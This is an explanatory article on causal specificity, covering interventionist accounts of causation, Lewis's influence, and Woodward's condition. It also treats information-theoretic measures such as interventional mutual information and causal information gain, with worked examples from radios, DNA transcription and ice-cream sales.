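# Causal specificity: measuring how finely a cause controls its effect

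## What causal specificity means

Causal specificity, a concept from the philosophy of causation, describes how finely changes in a cause control which state its effect takes. The usual illustration is a radio. Whether a listener hears the news depends on both the on/off switch and the tuning dial, so both are causes. But turning the dial brings in one station after another, while the switch only determines whether any station comes in at all. The dial is therefore a much more specific cause of what comes out of the speaker than the switch is.

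Philosophers took an interest in this difference because most events have many causes and people name only a few of them. Someone explaining a fire mentions the struck match and leaves out the oxygen, though the fire needed both. The problem of causal selection is whether anything in the world favours one cause over another, or whether the choice only reflects the speaker's interests, as John Stuart Mill thought. In biology the problem became a long dispute about genes. To make an RNA molecule, a cell needs a stretch of DNA to copy, RNA polymerase (the enzyme that does the copying) and much else. Defenders of "causal parity" hold that there is no objective difference in kind between the DNA and the other causes. Their opponents, as Ferreira Ruiz (2021) recounts in *What is Causal Specificity About, and What is it Good for*, reply that DNA is a specific cause and the polymerase is not, or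 is much less so.

### Interventions

Current definitions of specificity rest on the interventionist account of causation, which the philosopher James Woodward set out in a 2003 book. It treats causes and effects as variables, which are features that can take more than one value. The radio's switch, for example, has two values and its dial has many. Bourrat (2018), in *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity*, gives the minimal criterion that C is a cause of E if at least one intervention on C changes the value of E, given some set of background conditions.

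This account depends on what counts as an intervention. Roughly, an intervention is a change to C from outside that can affect E only through C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives four conditions. First, the intervention alone must fix the value of C, so that C's usual causes no longer affect it. Second, the intervention must not affect E without going through C, as happens when being handed a pill makes patients feel better even though the drug in it does nothing. Third, nothing that causes the intervention may affect E without going through C. Fourth, the other causes of E, except those on the path through C, must keep the values they had.

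The standard test case is a barometer. A fall in air pressure moves the needle and also brings a storm, so the needle is a good predictor of storms. Yet nobody can raise a storm by pushing the needle down with a finger. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference, in which do(B = low) means that someone has set the barometer reading B to "low", as opposed to having seen it there. If S stands for the storm, then

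P(S | B = low) ≠ P(S), but P(S | do(B = low)) = P(S).

A low barometer reading is evidence of a coming storm, but setting the needle low by hand doesn't change the odds of one, because it breaks the link between the air pressure and the reading. Two variables with a common cause can therefore be correlated without either causing the other. However, if an experimenter first checks the air pressure and then sets the needle to match, the needle and the storm will still be correlated, however freely the experimenter acts. The third of the four conditions excludes that case.

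Interventions need not involve people (the moon causes tides, though no one can move it), but they do involve causation, since setting a variable means causing it to have a value. So the account does not reduce causal facts to non-causal ones. The Encyclopedia entry argues that this circularity is harmless. To test whether C causes E, an experimenter needs to know about some other causal links, such as whether the intervention affects E by a route that bypasses C, but does not need to know already whether C causes E.

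Weber (2006), in *The Central Dogma as a Thesis of Causal Specificity*, interprets a classic molecular biology experiment in terms of causal specificity. In 1956 Heinz Fraenkel-Conrat separated particles of tobacco mosaic virus into RNA and protein, then assembled hybrids with the RNA of a strain called HR and the protein coat of another strain. Plants infected with the hybrids produced new virus with HR coats. Swapping the RNA changed the protein of the next generation, but swapping the protein did not change the RNA, so the RNA is a cause of the virus's protein and not the other way around.

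Under the minimal criterion, something either is a cause or is not. A radio's switch and dial both satisfy it, as do RNA polymerase and DNA. Describing how these causes differ requires a further idea.

### From Lewis's influence to Woodward's condition

The further idea began as a theory of causation itself. In 2000 the philosopher David Lewis proposed that causation is a matter of what he called influence. Take an event C and a range of "not-too-distant alterations" of it, such as the same event happening a moment later or a little differently. C influences E if, for a substantial range of these alterations, each would have brought about a corresponding alteration of E, with at least some of those alterations of E differing from one another. C causes E if it influences E directly or through a chain of influence. Suppose a sniper shoots someone while a dog barks in the distance. Small changes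 to the shot would have greatly changed the victim's fate, while small changes to the bark would have made almost no difference, so the theory correctly identifies the shot as the cause.

Schaffer (2001), who uses that example in *Causation, influence, and effluence*, also describes a case in which the theory fails in two ways. Pam is in a room with a single button, Bob is in a room with a vast switchboard, and Vic sits in a chair, covered with electrodes. Pam presses her button, Bob just watches, and the current electrocutes Vic. Pam's press plainly caused the electrocution, but it had very little influence on it, because Vic would have suffered the same shock whether she used her left forefinger, her right thumb or her nose. She does control when the shock comes, but Schaffer removes most of that control too, by supposing that Bob would have stepped in if Pam had delayed by a millisecond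 and that her button started to work only at the moment she pressed it. She can then change the timing of the shock by only a millisecond. Bob could have added current of his own or sent Pam's through different electrodes, so his watching has enormous influence on what happens to Vic, even though it did not cause the electrocution.

A defender of Lewis might object that working the switchboard is too distant an alteration of merely watching. Schaffer answers by adding motion detectors to the room, so that Bob need only raise a hand or stick out his tongue. The defender might instead accept that Bob's watching is a cause, but Schaffer thinks causation could then no longer explain other things it is supposed to explain, such as perception. A patient in a laboratory might hallucinate, by luck, a scene exactly like the one in front of him, including the experimenter. He would not be seeing the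 experimenter. But the experimenter could have turned a knob and changed the hallucination, so on the influence theory the experimenter's presence would count as a cause of it, and the patient would count as seeing him. Schaffer thinks Lewis left out the physical process that connects Pam's hand, but not Bob's, to Vic.

According to Ferreira Ruiz, philosophers of causation broadly agree that influence fails as a definition of causation. Pam's button is a switch, and Bob's board is a bank of dials. Influence correctly identifies whose equipment gave finer control over what happened to Vic, but that person is not the one who electrocuted him. Influence therefore survives Schaffer's objection as a way of comparing causes, provided that what counts as a cause is settled separately.

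In *Causes that Make a Difference*, Waters (2007) asked why biologists put genes in the foreground and treat the rest of the cell as background, when both are equally necessary. His main answer was that some causes make an actual difference in a population and others only a potential one. If one match in a box of dry matches is struck and catches fire, the striking accounts for the difference between that match and its neighbours. The oxygen does not, because every match was surrounded by it. In Weber's summary of the definition, X is *the* actual difference maker for Y in a population if X causes Y, Y actually varies there, the causal relation holds across the values that other variables actually take, and the variation in X fully accounts for the variation in Y. If X accounts for only part of the variation, it is *an* actual difference maker.

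DNA passes the stricter test in bacteria. In eukaryotes, whose cells have a nucleus, so do other causes. Different polymerases make actual differences to the product, as do splicing factors, which cut an RNA transcript and join the pieces in different ways. Waters therefore needed a second criterion to distinguish DNA, and he took it from Lewis. Many different changes in the DNA sequence produce many different changes in the RNA, while changes in the polymerase mostly slow or stop synthesis.

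Northcott (2009), in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, granted that researchers may sometimes be right to focus on genes but denied that the framework of actual difference makers overcomes the parity thesis. The framework also leaves open whether a comparison of causes should consider only the variation that occurs or all the variation that could occur.

Weber raised a different objection before Waters's paper appeared in print. Waters had treated specificity as something that DNA has and the other factors in a eukaryotic cell lack. Weber pointed out that Lewis's pattern is very easy to satisfy. Even a light switch, with two positions and two results, satisfies it unless we require a minimum number of values, and Weber saw no principled way to choose that number. He concluded that specificity comes in degrees. Eukaryotic cells typically have three RNA polymerases, so the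 choice of polymerase is a variable with three values, while its effect has only two, since the cell either transcribes the gene or does not. Splicing factors are more specific, because a cell can use them to make a considerable variety of proteins from one gene. Changing the DNA or RNA sequence can produce vastly more proteins still. On this view, Fraenkel-Conrat's experiment established the direction of causation but very little about specificity, because he compared only two kinds of RNA.

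Counting the values of a cause and its effect is a start, but it doesn't show which values of the cause produce which values of the effect. A dial with a thousand positions, on a radio that could receive a thousand stations, is not much use if 990 of the positions bring in the same station.

Most later work takes as its reference point a definition from Woodward (2009) that addresses exactly this. His *Causation in Biology* circulated as a preprint before a journal published it in 2010. Woodward combined Waters's claim about DNA with Lewis's pattern and restated both in terms of interventions. The resulting definition is called INF, for influence. In Ferreira Ruiz's slightly simplified wording, C and E each have a number of possible states, and a mapping F leads from the states of C to the states of E. F must meet four conditions.

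Many states of C must each lead to a single state of E. On the radio, a given dial position brings in the same station each time. Not too many states of C may lead to the same state of E, so the dial must not have long stretches where turning it changes nothing. Most states of E must result from some state of C, so the dial must be able to tune in most stations. Finally, F must describe what would happen under interventions. Many radios display the station's name, which matches the station at least as well as the dial position does, but this match does not count because changing the letters on the display would not retune the radio.

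In the ideal case, F is a bijection, so each state of the cause corresponds to exactly one state of the effect and vice versa. Real cases fall short of this, and Woodward proposes that a causal relation is more specific the closer it comes. The relation between DNA and RNA comes fairly close, since many changes in the DNA sequence, though not all, correspond to different RNA sequences.

Two features of INF later caused problems. First, the words "many", "not too many" and "most" have no numbers attached, so two people can accept the definition and still disagree about whether a particular enzyme meets it. Second, INF requires both many states and a nearly one-to-one mapping, which are separate properties. An on/off switch is a perfect bijection, since "on" gives sound and "off" gives silence, and it differs from a dial only in having fewer positions. Bourrat and Ferreira Ruiz have both since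 argued that the two properties need separate treatment.

Woodward also recognised another sense of specificity, in which the ideal is one cause to one effect. He mostly applied it to whole variables rather than their values, so the relationship between C and E is more specific when C affects few other things and few other things affect E. A doorbell button does well by this standard because it only rings the bell, though it ranks low on INF because it is just a switch. A dial that tuned a radio but also adjusted the heating and dimmed the lights would give fine control over the station, but it would be far from the ideal of one cause to one effect.

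### Stability and proportionality

The same paper by Woodward discusses two other features by which causes differ, both easy to confuse with specificity. Stability is the degree to which a causal relation stays the same when background conditions change. If an old radio's tuning drifts as the set warms up, its dial is a specific cause at any given temperature, but the relation between position and station is unstable. The radio's switch may work in any weather for thirty years, which makes it a stable cause but not a specific one.

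Proportionality concerns whether a description of the cause has the right amount of detail for the effect. Suppose a pigeon trained to peck at anything red sees a scarlet card and pecks it. Saying that the card's being scarlet caused the pecking adds a detail that made no difference, since the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson card. "Red" is the proportional description because the pigeon pecks at all red cards and no others. But the cause and the effect each have only two states here, so a perfectly proportional cause can still give only coarse control over its effect.

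### Other things called specificity

Biologists used the word "specificity" long before philosophers of causation did, and usually for something else. An enzyme is specific if it acts on one kind of molecule and ignores similar ones, and an antibody is specific if it binds to one target. Fraenkel-Conrat relied on this property to tell his viruses apart, because a serum raised against HR protein did not react with the other strains. In this sense, a molecule is more specific the fewer partners it has. This resembles the ideal of one cause to one effect, and Bourrat lists immunology and the study of enzymes among the fields where that ideal appears. But specificity of this kind does not guarantee fine control, since an enzyme that acts on a single substrate may only turn one reaction on or off. A biochemist would call that enzyme highly specific, though it is switch-like in Woodward's terms.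 Francis Crick's usage was closer to the philosophers'. When he wrote in 1958 that the specificity of a nucleic acid lies solely in the sequence of its bases, he had in mind how one sequence determines another.

Epidemiologists use "specificity" in a different sense. In 1965 Austin Bradford Hill listed nine considerations for judging whether an observed association is causal, and specificity was the third. Hill saw a strong argument for causation when a disease was confined to particular workers and their work was not associated with other causes of death. He also treated specificity as a matter of degree. If smoking is associated with a rise of 10, 20 or even 50% in other causes of death but a rise of 900 to 1,000% in lung cancer, the association is still specific in its magnitude. Miao (2025), in *Leveraging specificity for causal inference in observational studies*, calls specificity perhaps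 the most controversial of the nine, and a number of epidemiologists reject it as a general rule. Smoking shows why, since it causes lung cancer even though it also causes many other cancers, heart disease and lung disease.

Hill's criterion and Woodward's condition, INF, have different purposes. Hill looked at how few outcomes go with an exposure as evidence that an association is causal. INF applies to a relation already known or assumed to be causal, and concerns how many states of a single outcome the cause can select. The terms are easy to confuse because Miao's framework includes a "causal specificity assumption", which limits how many causes each outcome has and how many outcomes each treatment affects. This assumption concerns the breadth of causal effects, so a treatment that satisfies it could still control an outcome either coarsely, like a switch, or finely, like a dial.

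### Entropy and mutual information

To replace "many" and "most" with numbers, philosophers borrowed three quantities from information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948. A die can illustrate all three.

Entropy, written H, is the average uncertainty about a variable's value. For a variable E whose values e have probabilities p(e), it is

H(E) = −Σ p(e) log₂ p(e),

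and the unit is the bit. When all the values are equally likely, the formula comes down to log₂ of the number of values. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a fair die has log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. A loaded die that always lands on six has an entropy of zero, because there is nothing left to find out.

Conditional entropy, H(E|C), is the average uncertainty about E that remains once the value of C is known. Suppose someone throws the fair die out of sight and announces only whether the result is odd or even. Either announcement leaves three equally likely faces, so the conditional entropy is log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits.

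Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(C;E) = H(E) − H(E|C).

For the announcement, it is 2.58 − 1.58, or exactly 1 bit. Announcing the exact number would remove all the uncertainty and so carry 2.58 bits.

An announcement does not make the die land on anything, so none of this is causal yet. Let C be a variable that a person can set, and let Ĉ mean that its value comes from an intervention. Suppose a machine places the die on the table and has a lever with six positions, one for each face. If the operator is equally likely to choose any position, the interventional mutual information I(Ĉ;E) is 2.58 bits. If the lever instead has only two positions, "odd" and "even", and chance decides among the three faces, I(Ĉ;E) falls to 1 bit. Now suppose a screen shows which face is up. Anyone who reads the screen knows the result, so the ordinary mutual information between screen and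 die is 2.58 bits, the maximum possible. But typing a different number onto the screen does not move the die, so the interventional mutual information from screen to die is zero.

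## Calculating specificity in bits

Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, proposed interventional mutual information as a measure of how specific a cause is in Woodward's sense:

I(Ĉ;E) = H(E) − H(E|Ĉ).

Both terms describe the uncertainty of a bystander who knows how likely an operator is to choose each setting of the cause. H(E) is the bystander's uncertainty about the effect before learning which setting the operator chose, and H(E|Ĉ) is the average uncertainty afterwards.

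To calculate it, list the settings and give each one a probability, p(ĉ). These probabilities make up the intervention distribution. Then find the distribution of the effect under each setting, p(e|ĉ), from an experiment or a model. Each of these distributions has an entropy, and the average of those entropies, weighted by p(ĉ), is H(E|Ĉ). Averaging the distributions themselves, with the same weights, gives the overall distribution of the effect,

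p(e) = Σ_c p(ĉ) p(e|ĉ),

and the entropy of that distribution is H(E). The last step is to subtract.

The two terms can also go into a single formula, because both are sums over the same pairs of settings and outcomes:

H(E) = −Σ_c Σ_e p(ĉ) p(e|ĉ) log₂ p(e)

H(E|Ĉ) = −Σ_c Σ_e p(ĉ) p(e|ĉ) log₂ p(e|ĉ)

Subtracting one from the other leaves

I(Ĉ;E) = Σ_c p(ĉ) Σ_e p(e|ĉ) log₂ [p(e|ĉ) / p(e)].

The fraction compares how probable an outcome is under one setting with how probable it is overall. If the setting makes no difference, every fraction is 1 and every logarithm is 0, so the total is 0. Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani had published this formula in 2008 under the name "information flow", weighting each value of the cause by how often it occurs when nobody intervenes.

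### Four small mappings

Specificity depends on the intervention distribution and, as Griffiths and colleagues showed, is not well defined without one. Four small mappings with equally likely settings are enough to show what each term contributes.

| Mapping | What the settings do | H(E) | Uncertainty left once the setting is known | I(Ĉ;E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | Four settings, each with its own outcome | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
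| No dependence | Four settings, each followed by any of four outcomes with equal chance | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| One-to-many | Two settings, each followed by one of two outcomes of its own, with equal chance | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Many-to-one | Four settings, two for each of two outcomes | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

H(E) is 2 bits both when the mapping is one-to-one and when the effect does not depend on the cause, because in both cases the effect is equally likely to be in any of four states. H(E) alone therefore measures only how much the effect varies. Subtracting H(E|Ĉ) removes the variation due to chance.

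A one-to-many mapping loses one bit to chance because the operator can choose a pair of outcomes but not which member of the pair occurs. A many-to-one mapping involves no chance. Its lower score comes entirely from a lower H(E), since four settings produce only two outcomes and the operator has fewer to choose from. The two mappings therefore fail different parts of Woodward's condition, INF.

Yet both mappings score 1 bit, so the two failures can't be distinguished by the score alone. They differ in how much uncertainty about the setting remains once the outcome is known. An outcome of the one-to-many mapping identifies the setting that produced it, while an outcome of the many-to-one mapping leaves two possible settings, or 1 bit of uncertainty. Bourrat measures one-to-one specificity with variation of information, which accounts for the uncertainty in both directions.

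The formula also gives a value for the thousand-position dial that brings in the same station at 990 of its positions. If the other ten positions each bring in a unique station, H(E) is only 0.11 bits. The position fully determines the station, so the specificity is also 0.11 bits. A dial with a different station at each of its thousand positions would have a specificity of 9.97 bits.

### A dial and a switch

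A radio dial has eight equally likely positions, each with a different station. The uncertainty about which station is playing, H(E), is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Knowing the dial's position removes all of that uncertainty, so the dial's specificity is 3 bits.

Now suppose the dial is loose. It lands on the chosen station half the time and on each of the two neighbouring stations a quarter of the time. (The dial goes round in a circle, so station 8 is next to station 1.) All eight stations are still equally likely overall, and H(E) is still 3 bits. But someone who knows the chosen position is left with an uncertainty of

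½ log₂ 2 + ¼ log₂ 4 + ¼ log₂ 4 = 1.5 bits.

The specificity of the loose dial is therefore 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 bits, slightly less than the log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of a reliable dial with only three stations.

An on/off switch that always works has 1 bit of specificity, because H(E) is 1 bit and knowing the switch's position removes all uncertainty about E. No two-position switch can have more, because I(Ĉ;E) never exceeds H(Ĉ), the uncertainty about the setting, which is at most 1 bit for two settings. So the loose dial is more specific than the switch, even though it misses the chosen station half the time.

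Specificity in bits doesn't depend on the size of the difference between "on" and "off". A switch for a reading lamp and a switch that cuts power to a city both have 1 bit if they work every time. Specificity therefore differs from the average causal effect, a common statistical measure that compares an outcome's mean under one setting with its mean under another. Schamberg, Chapman and colleagues (2020), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, note that information measures aren't expressed in the outcome's own units, such as dollars, but can detect effects on more than the mean, such as on how much an outcome varies. Suppose one setting of a heater keeps a room at exactly 20 degrees, while the other leaves it at either 10 or 30 degrees with equal chance. The mean is 20 degrees under both settings, so the average causal effect is zero. The interventional mutual information is 1 bit, because anyone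 who knows the temperature knows which setting produced it.

### Why observed information misleads

Mutual information calculated from observations alone can pick out the wrong variable to intervene on. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2023), in *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control*, give the example of an ice-cream shop whose daily sales are low, medium or high. The weather is warm on half the days, and the shop advertises on one day in four, whatever the weather. Sales are low on cold days without advertising, and warm weather and advertising each raise them by one level. Warm weather also leads more people to wear shorts.

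Sales are then low with probability 3/8, medium with probability 1/2 and high with probability 1/8, so their entropy is 1.41 bits. The number of people in shorts is a good guide to the temperature, and so to sales. Knowing it reduces the uncertainty about sales to 0.85 bits, so shorts-wearing carries 0.56 bits of information about sales (0.55 if the entropies are not rounded first). Knowing whether the shop advertised leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, all from the weather, so advertising carries only 0.41 bits. An owner who relied on these figures to boost sales would try to get more people into shorts rather than advertise.

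Interventions reverse the ranking. If the owner handed out free shorts, the weather and the distribution of sales would stay the same. The entropy of sales would remain at 1.41 bits however many people wore shorts, so shorts-wearing gives no control over sales. If the owner decides whether to advertise, the remaining uncertainty is 1 bit either way, and the reduction of 0.41 bits is a real effect of advertising. Simoes and colleagues had machine learning in mind, where methods for explaining a model's predictions often rate an input as important because it predicts the outcome, even if changing that input would not change the outcome in reality.

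Ordinary mutual information is also symmetric, so sales carry as much information about shorts-wearing as shorts-wearing carries about sales, and the same is true of sales and advertising. Mutual information calculated from interventions can differ by direction. Advertising affects sales, but if the owner fixed the day's sales by buying up the stock, that would not change whether the shop had advertised. In a causal model without loops, the interventional measure is zero in at least one of the two directions.

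### Which entropy to subtract from

Although Simoes and colleagues arrive at 0.41 bits for advertising, what they calculate is not quite I(Ĉ;E). The term H(E) is easy to read in two ways. It could be the entropy of the effect while an operator is setting the cause, which is how uncertain the bystander is. It could also be the entropy of the effect before anyone intervened, when the cause still depended on its usual causes. A true mutual information takes both of its terms from the same probability distribution, so H(E) has to be the entropy under the chosen interventions. Simoes and colleagues start instead from the entropy before any intervention, and call the result "causal information gain". Writing H₀(E) for that earlier entropy,

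causal information gain = H₀(E) − H(E|Ĉ) = I(Ĉ;E) + [H₀(E) − H(E)].

The two quantities are equal if the owner of the ice-cream shop advertises on a random quarter of days, the usual frequency. If the owner advertises on a random half of days, the probabilities of low, medium and high sales become 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. H(E) rises to 1.5 bits and the mutual information to 0.5 bits. If the owner advertises every day, the mutual information is zero, because the bystander already knows the setting. Causal information gain is 0.41 bits in all three cases.

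The disagreement can be much larger. Suppose a tap completely controls whether water flows through a pipe, and the tap has always been open. The water is certain to flow, so H₀(E) is 0. Someone who sets the tap knows whether water will flow, so H(E|Ĉ) is also 0, and the causal information gain is 0 bits. But if an operator opens or closes the tap with equal chance, a bystander who can't see the tap has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether water is flowing. Knowing the tap's position removes all of it, so the interventional mutual information is 1 bit.

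The correct value for the tap's specificity is 1 bit. Woodward's condition concerns what would happen under interventions, and the tap controls the water equally well whether or not anyone has ever closed it. Causal information gain instead shows whether intervening would make the outcome more predictable than leaving things alone. A factory manager trying to reduce variation in a product might want to know that, but the answer depends on how much the product already varies.

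Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain*, later proved that causal information gain can be negative. Their example works like a lamp with a faulty switch. In one position the lamp is always off, and in the other it is on half the time. People leave the switch in the "off" position 90% of the time, so the lamp is on only 5% of the time and H₀(E) is 0.29 bits. An operator who chooses the two positions equally often leaves an average uncertainty of 0.5 bits, so the gain is −0.21 bits. The printed proof gives H₀(E) as 2.04 bits, which is impossible for an effect with two states and would make the gain positive, but the result holds with the correct figure. Under the operator's choices, the lamp is on a quarter of the time, so H(E) is 0.81 bits and the interventional mutual information is positive, at 0.31 bits.

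In the same paper, Simoes and colleagues explain why the mutual information cannot be negative. They show that H(E|Ĉ) is an ordinary conditional entropy when an operator sets the cause at random. Learning the value of one variable never increases the average uncertainty about another, so H(E|Ĉ) cannot exceed the entropy of the effect in that situation. It can exceed H₀(E), which is the entropy of the effect in a different situation.

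They also found that causal information gain can increase along a causal chain. Suppose a machine has two buttons that people normally press equally often. One drops a red or an orange ball, with equal chance, and the other drops a blue ball. A lamp lights up if the ball is blue. If an operator always presses the red-or-orange button, the uncertainty about the ball's colour falls from 1.5 bits to 1, a gain of 0.5 bits. The uncertainty about the lamp falls from 1 bit to 0, a gain of 1 bit. By this measure, the button seems to control the lamp better than the ball, though it affects the lamp only through the ball. Interventional mutual information never increases along a simple chain like this. It is zero here for both the ball and the lamp, because the operator always presses the same button and the bystander has nothing to learn about which button was pressed.

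### Is causation the same as non-zero specificity?

The choice of baseline also matters to a disagreement about whether specificity could be used to test for causation. According to Simoes and colleagues (2023), *Comparing Causes* (Pocheville, Griffiths and Stotz, 2017) stated without proof that "causation is equivalent to non-zero specificity". If so, we could use a single number to tell both whether C causes E and how finely C controls it.

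Simoes and colleagues accept only half of this. They prove that if the causal information gain is not zero, the cause affects the outcome, but they argue that a cause can also affect the outcome when the gain is zero. Their example works like the light on a staircase, with one switch upstairs and one downstairs, where the light is on when both switches are in the same position. Suppose the upstairs switch is down 90% of the time, and people downstairs set their switch to match it 90% of the time, so the light is on 90% of the time.

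Now someone sets the downstairs switch without looking at the one upstairs. If the downstairs switch is down, the light is on whenever the upstairs switch is also down, which is 90% of the time. If it is up, the light is on only 10% of the time. A 90–10 split has an entropy of 0.47 bits whether the light is mostly on or mostly off, so H₀(E) and H(E|Ĉ) are both 0.47 bits. The causal information gain is therefore zero, even though the downstairs switch affects the light.

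This is a sound objection to using causal information gain as a test for causation, but it doesn't refute the claim about specificity if specificity is interventional mutual information. When an operator chooses the two positions of the downstairs switch equally often, the light is on half the time and H(E) is 1 bit. Subtracting 0.47 leaves a mutual information of 0.53 bits. An error in the published proof obscures this. Simoes and colleagues list the same distribution of the effect for both settings, which would make the mutual information zero too, but their model's equations give a 90% chance that the light is on for one setting and 10% for the other.

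The equivalence nearly holds for interventional mutual information. As long as every setting of the cause has some chance of being chosen, I(Ĉ;E) is above zero whenever at least two settings give the effect different probability distributions. But it can still be zero for a cause whose effects cancel across contexts, as they would on the staircase if the upstairs switch were up exactly half the time.

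### Which settings supply the bits

I(Ĉ;E) is an average over settings, so it can hide a setting that has a large effect. In an example from Schamberg and colleagues, winning a lottery has a large effect on how much a person spends each month, but so few people win that there is almost no uncertainty about whether a given person has won. The mutual information between the lottery and spending is therefore close to zero. It measures how much of the variation in spending across the population comes from the lottery, whereas the average causal effect measures how much winning changes spending.

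To recover the contribution of a single setting, they use part of the formula for I(Ĉ;E), the inner sum:

D(ĉ) = Σ_e p(e|ĉ) log₂ [p(e|ĉ) / p(e)].

This is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It equals the average number of extra bits needed to record the outcomes with a code designed for p(e) when they follow p(e|ĉ). Schamberg and colleagues call it the "specific total effect", though "specific" here only means that it is calculated for one value of the cause. They prove that averaging it over the cause's values, weighted by how often each occurs when nobody intervenes, gives Ay and Polani's information flow.

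On the thousand-position dial, each of the 990 positions that bring in the common station has a divergence of about 0.014 bits, and each of the other ten has 9.97 bits. Those ten supply nearly nine-tenths of the dial's 0.11 bits, even though a random turn of the dial would land on one of them only 1% of the time.

Another way to divide up the same total is to take the fall in entropy under each setting, H(E) − H(E|ĉ). The averages are identical, but the individual values can be very different. Suppose a bakery gives away samples on one day in seven. It sells out on 80% of those days and on 10% of other days, so it sells out on 20% of days overall. An 80–20 split and a 20–80 split have the same entropy, so the fall in entropy on sample days is zero. The divergence on those days is 1.2 bits, which correctly reflects the change from an unlikely outcome to a likely one.

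The average is 0.217 bits by either method. Measured by the fall in entropy, all of it comes from the ordinary days, when the outcome is more predictable than usual. Measured by divergence, 0.171 bits come from the sample days and the rest from the ordinary ones. These numbers come from Schamberg and colleagues, who prefer the divergence because it is zero only when a setting leaves the distribution of the effect unchanged. The fall in entropy is still useful for showing which settings make the outcome easier to predict.

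A setting can even have a large effect by making the outcome less predictable. In another of their examples, a second factor is present 10% of the time and gives the effect a 50% chance of occurring. This factor could be a loose wire in a device with a button and a lamp. In one button position, the lamp is on 10% of the time with sound wiring and 50% of the time with the loose wire, or 14% overall. The loose wire raises the entropy from 0.58 bits to 1 bit, so it contributes −0.42 bits by the entropy method. Its divergence is 0.53 bits, compared with 0.01 bits for sound wiring. The divergence shows that the loose wire changes the lamp's behaviour a lot, but not that it makes the lamp harder to control.

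Because bits are hard to interpret, Schamberg and colleagues also rescale the divergence to between 0 and 1 by dividing it by the sum of itself and H(E|ĉ). A setting of the reliable eight-station dial then scores 3/(3 + 0), or 1, and a setting of the loose dial scores 1.5/(1.5 + 1.5), or 0.5. But "on" and "off" also score 1 on a switch that always works. The rescaled figure measures how completely a setting determines the outcome, so it no longer distinguishes a reliable dial from a reliable switch.

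Schamberg and colleagues applied their measures to the El Niño–Southern Oscillation, a climate cycle in the tropical Pacific, and its effect on land temperatures in the Pacific Northwest of North America. They found that the two phases of the cycle affect those temperatures asymmetrically, which a single average would not have shown. The extra detail requires more data, because estimates for rare values of a cause are unreliable.

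## Choosing which interventions to count

The causal relation itself does not determine the probabilities of the interventions used to calculate I(Ĉ;E). For example, a complete circuit diagram of a radio would show which station each dial position brings in, but not how often anyone chooses each position.

Griffiths and colleagues use a simple model of a cell making RNA to show how much the probabilities matter. The cell contains one of four DNA sequences. It makes the matching RNA if RNA polymerase is present, and no RNA otherwise. The effect E therefore has five possible states, which are the four RNAs and no RNA.

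Suppose the four sequences are equally likely and the polymerase is present half the time. The cell then makes no RNA half the time and each of the four RNAs one-eighth of the time, so

H(E) = ½ log₂ 2 + 4 × ⅛ log₂ 8 = 2 bits.

Knowing the DNA sequence leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, because the polymerase may or may not be present. Knowing whether the polymerase is present also leaves 1 bit on average, since there is no uncertainty when it is absent and 2 bits when it is present. Both causes have a specificity of 1 bit, so by this calculation the sequence of a gene is no more specific than an on/off switch.

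If the polymerase is present 90% of the time, H(E) rises to 2.27 bits. Knowing the DNA leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about E, and knowing whether the polymerase is present leaves 1.8, so the DNA has a specificity of 1.8 bits and the polymerase 0.47. In general, if the polymerase is present with probability q, the DNA's specificity is 2q bits and the polymerase's is the entropy of a split between q and 1 − q.

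| How often the polymerase is present | Specificity of the DNA | Specificity of the polymerase |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 90% | 1.8 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Always | 2 bits | 0 bits |

When the enzyme is rare, the switch is more specific than the DNA. The chemistry and the probabilities of the four DNA sequences are the same in every row, so the DNA's specificity changes only because another cause is present more or less often. Measured specificity therefore depends on the probabilities of both the cause's settings and the background conditions.

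### Four intervention distributions

Griffiths and colleagues compare three ways of choosing the settings and their probabilities, each based on an earlier account of what makes genes special. A fourth way comes from information theory.

| Intervention distribution | Settings and probabilities | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Equal odds (Woodward) | Every possible setting, all equally likely | How finely could the cause control the effect if every setting were available? |
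| Population (Waters) | The settings found in a population, as often as they occur there | How much of the variation in this population comes from the cause? |
| Biologically normal (Weber) | The settings that natural processes could produce in a living organism | How finely could the cause control the effect without contrived interference? |
| Channel capacity | Possible settings, with whatever probabilities give the largest result | What is the most control an operator could have? |

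They interpret Woodward's condition INF, which refers to the possible states of a cause and not to how often they occur, as giving each state equal odds. The measured specificity then depends on how people divide up the settings. The thousand-position dial with 990 positions for one station has a specificity of only 0.11 bits at equal odds. If the manufacturer merged those 990 positions into one wide position, the dial would have 11 equally likely positions and a specificity of 3.46 bits, although a listener could still hear the same stations.

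If specificity is measured over the variation that actually occurs in a population, a cause that never varies, such as the tap that has always been open, has zero specificity, even if changing it would have large effects. Griffiths and colleagues call this measure SAD, for specific actual difference making, and base it on Waters's work. Weber, in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*, replies that Waters was less strict, requiring many but not all of a cause's possible states to occur in the population. States that could occur but don't may therefore still add to the cause's specificity.

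Weber proposes counting only settings in the biologically normal range, meaning those that some natural process would produce in a living organism. This range does not fix the probabilities of those settings, which Weber treats as equal in his calculations.

Channel capacity comes from Shannon's theory of communication, where it is the most information that a line can carry per use. For a causal relation, it is the largest value of I(Ĉ;E) that any intervention distribution gives:

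capacity = max I(Ĉ;E), over all choices of p(ĉ).

Suppose a cause has four settings, three of which have the same effect. If all four are equally likely, one outcome occurs three-quarters of the time and the other one-quarter. The setting fully determines the outcome, so the specificity is the entropy of that split, 0.81 bits. Choosing the fourth setting half the time, and dividing the other half among the remaining three in any way, makes both outcomes equally likely and raises the specificity to 1 bit. With only two outcomes, no distribution can give more, so the capacity is 1 bit.

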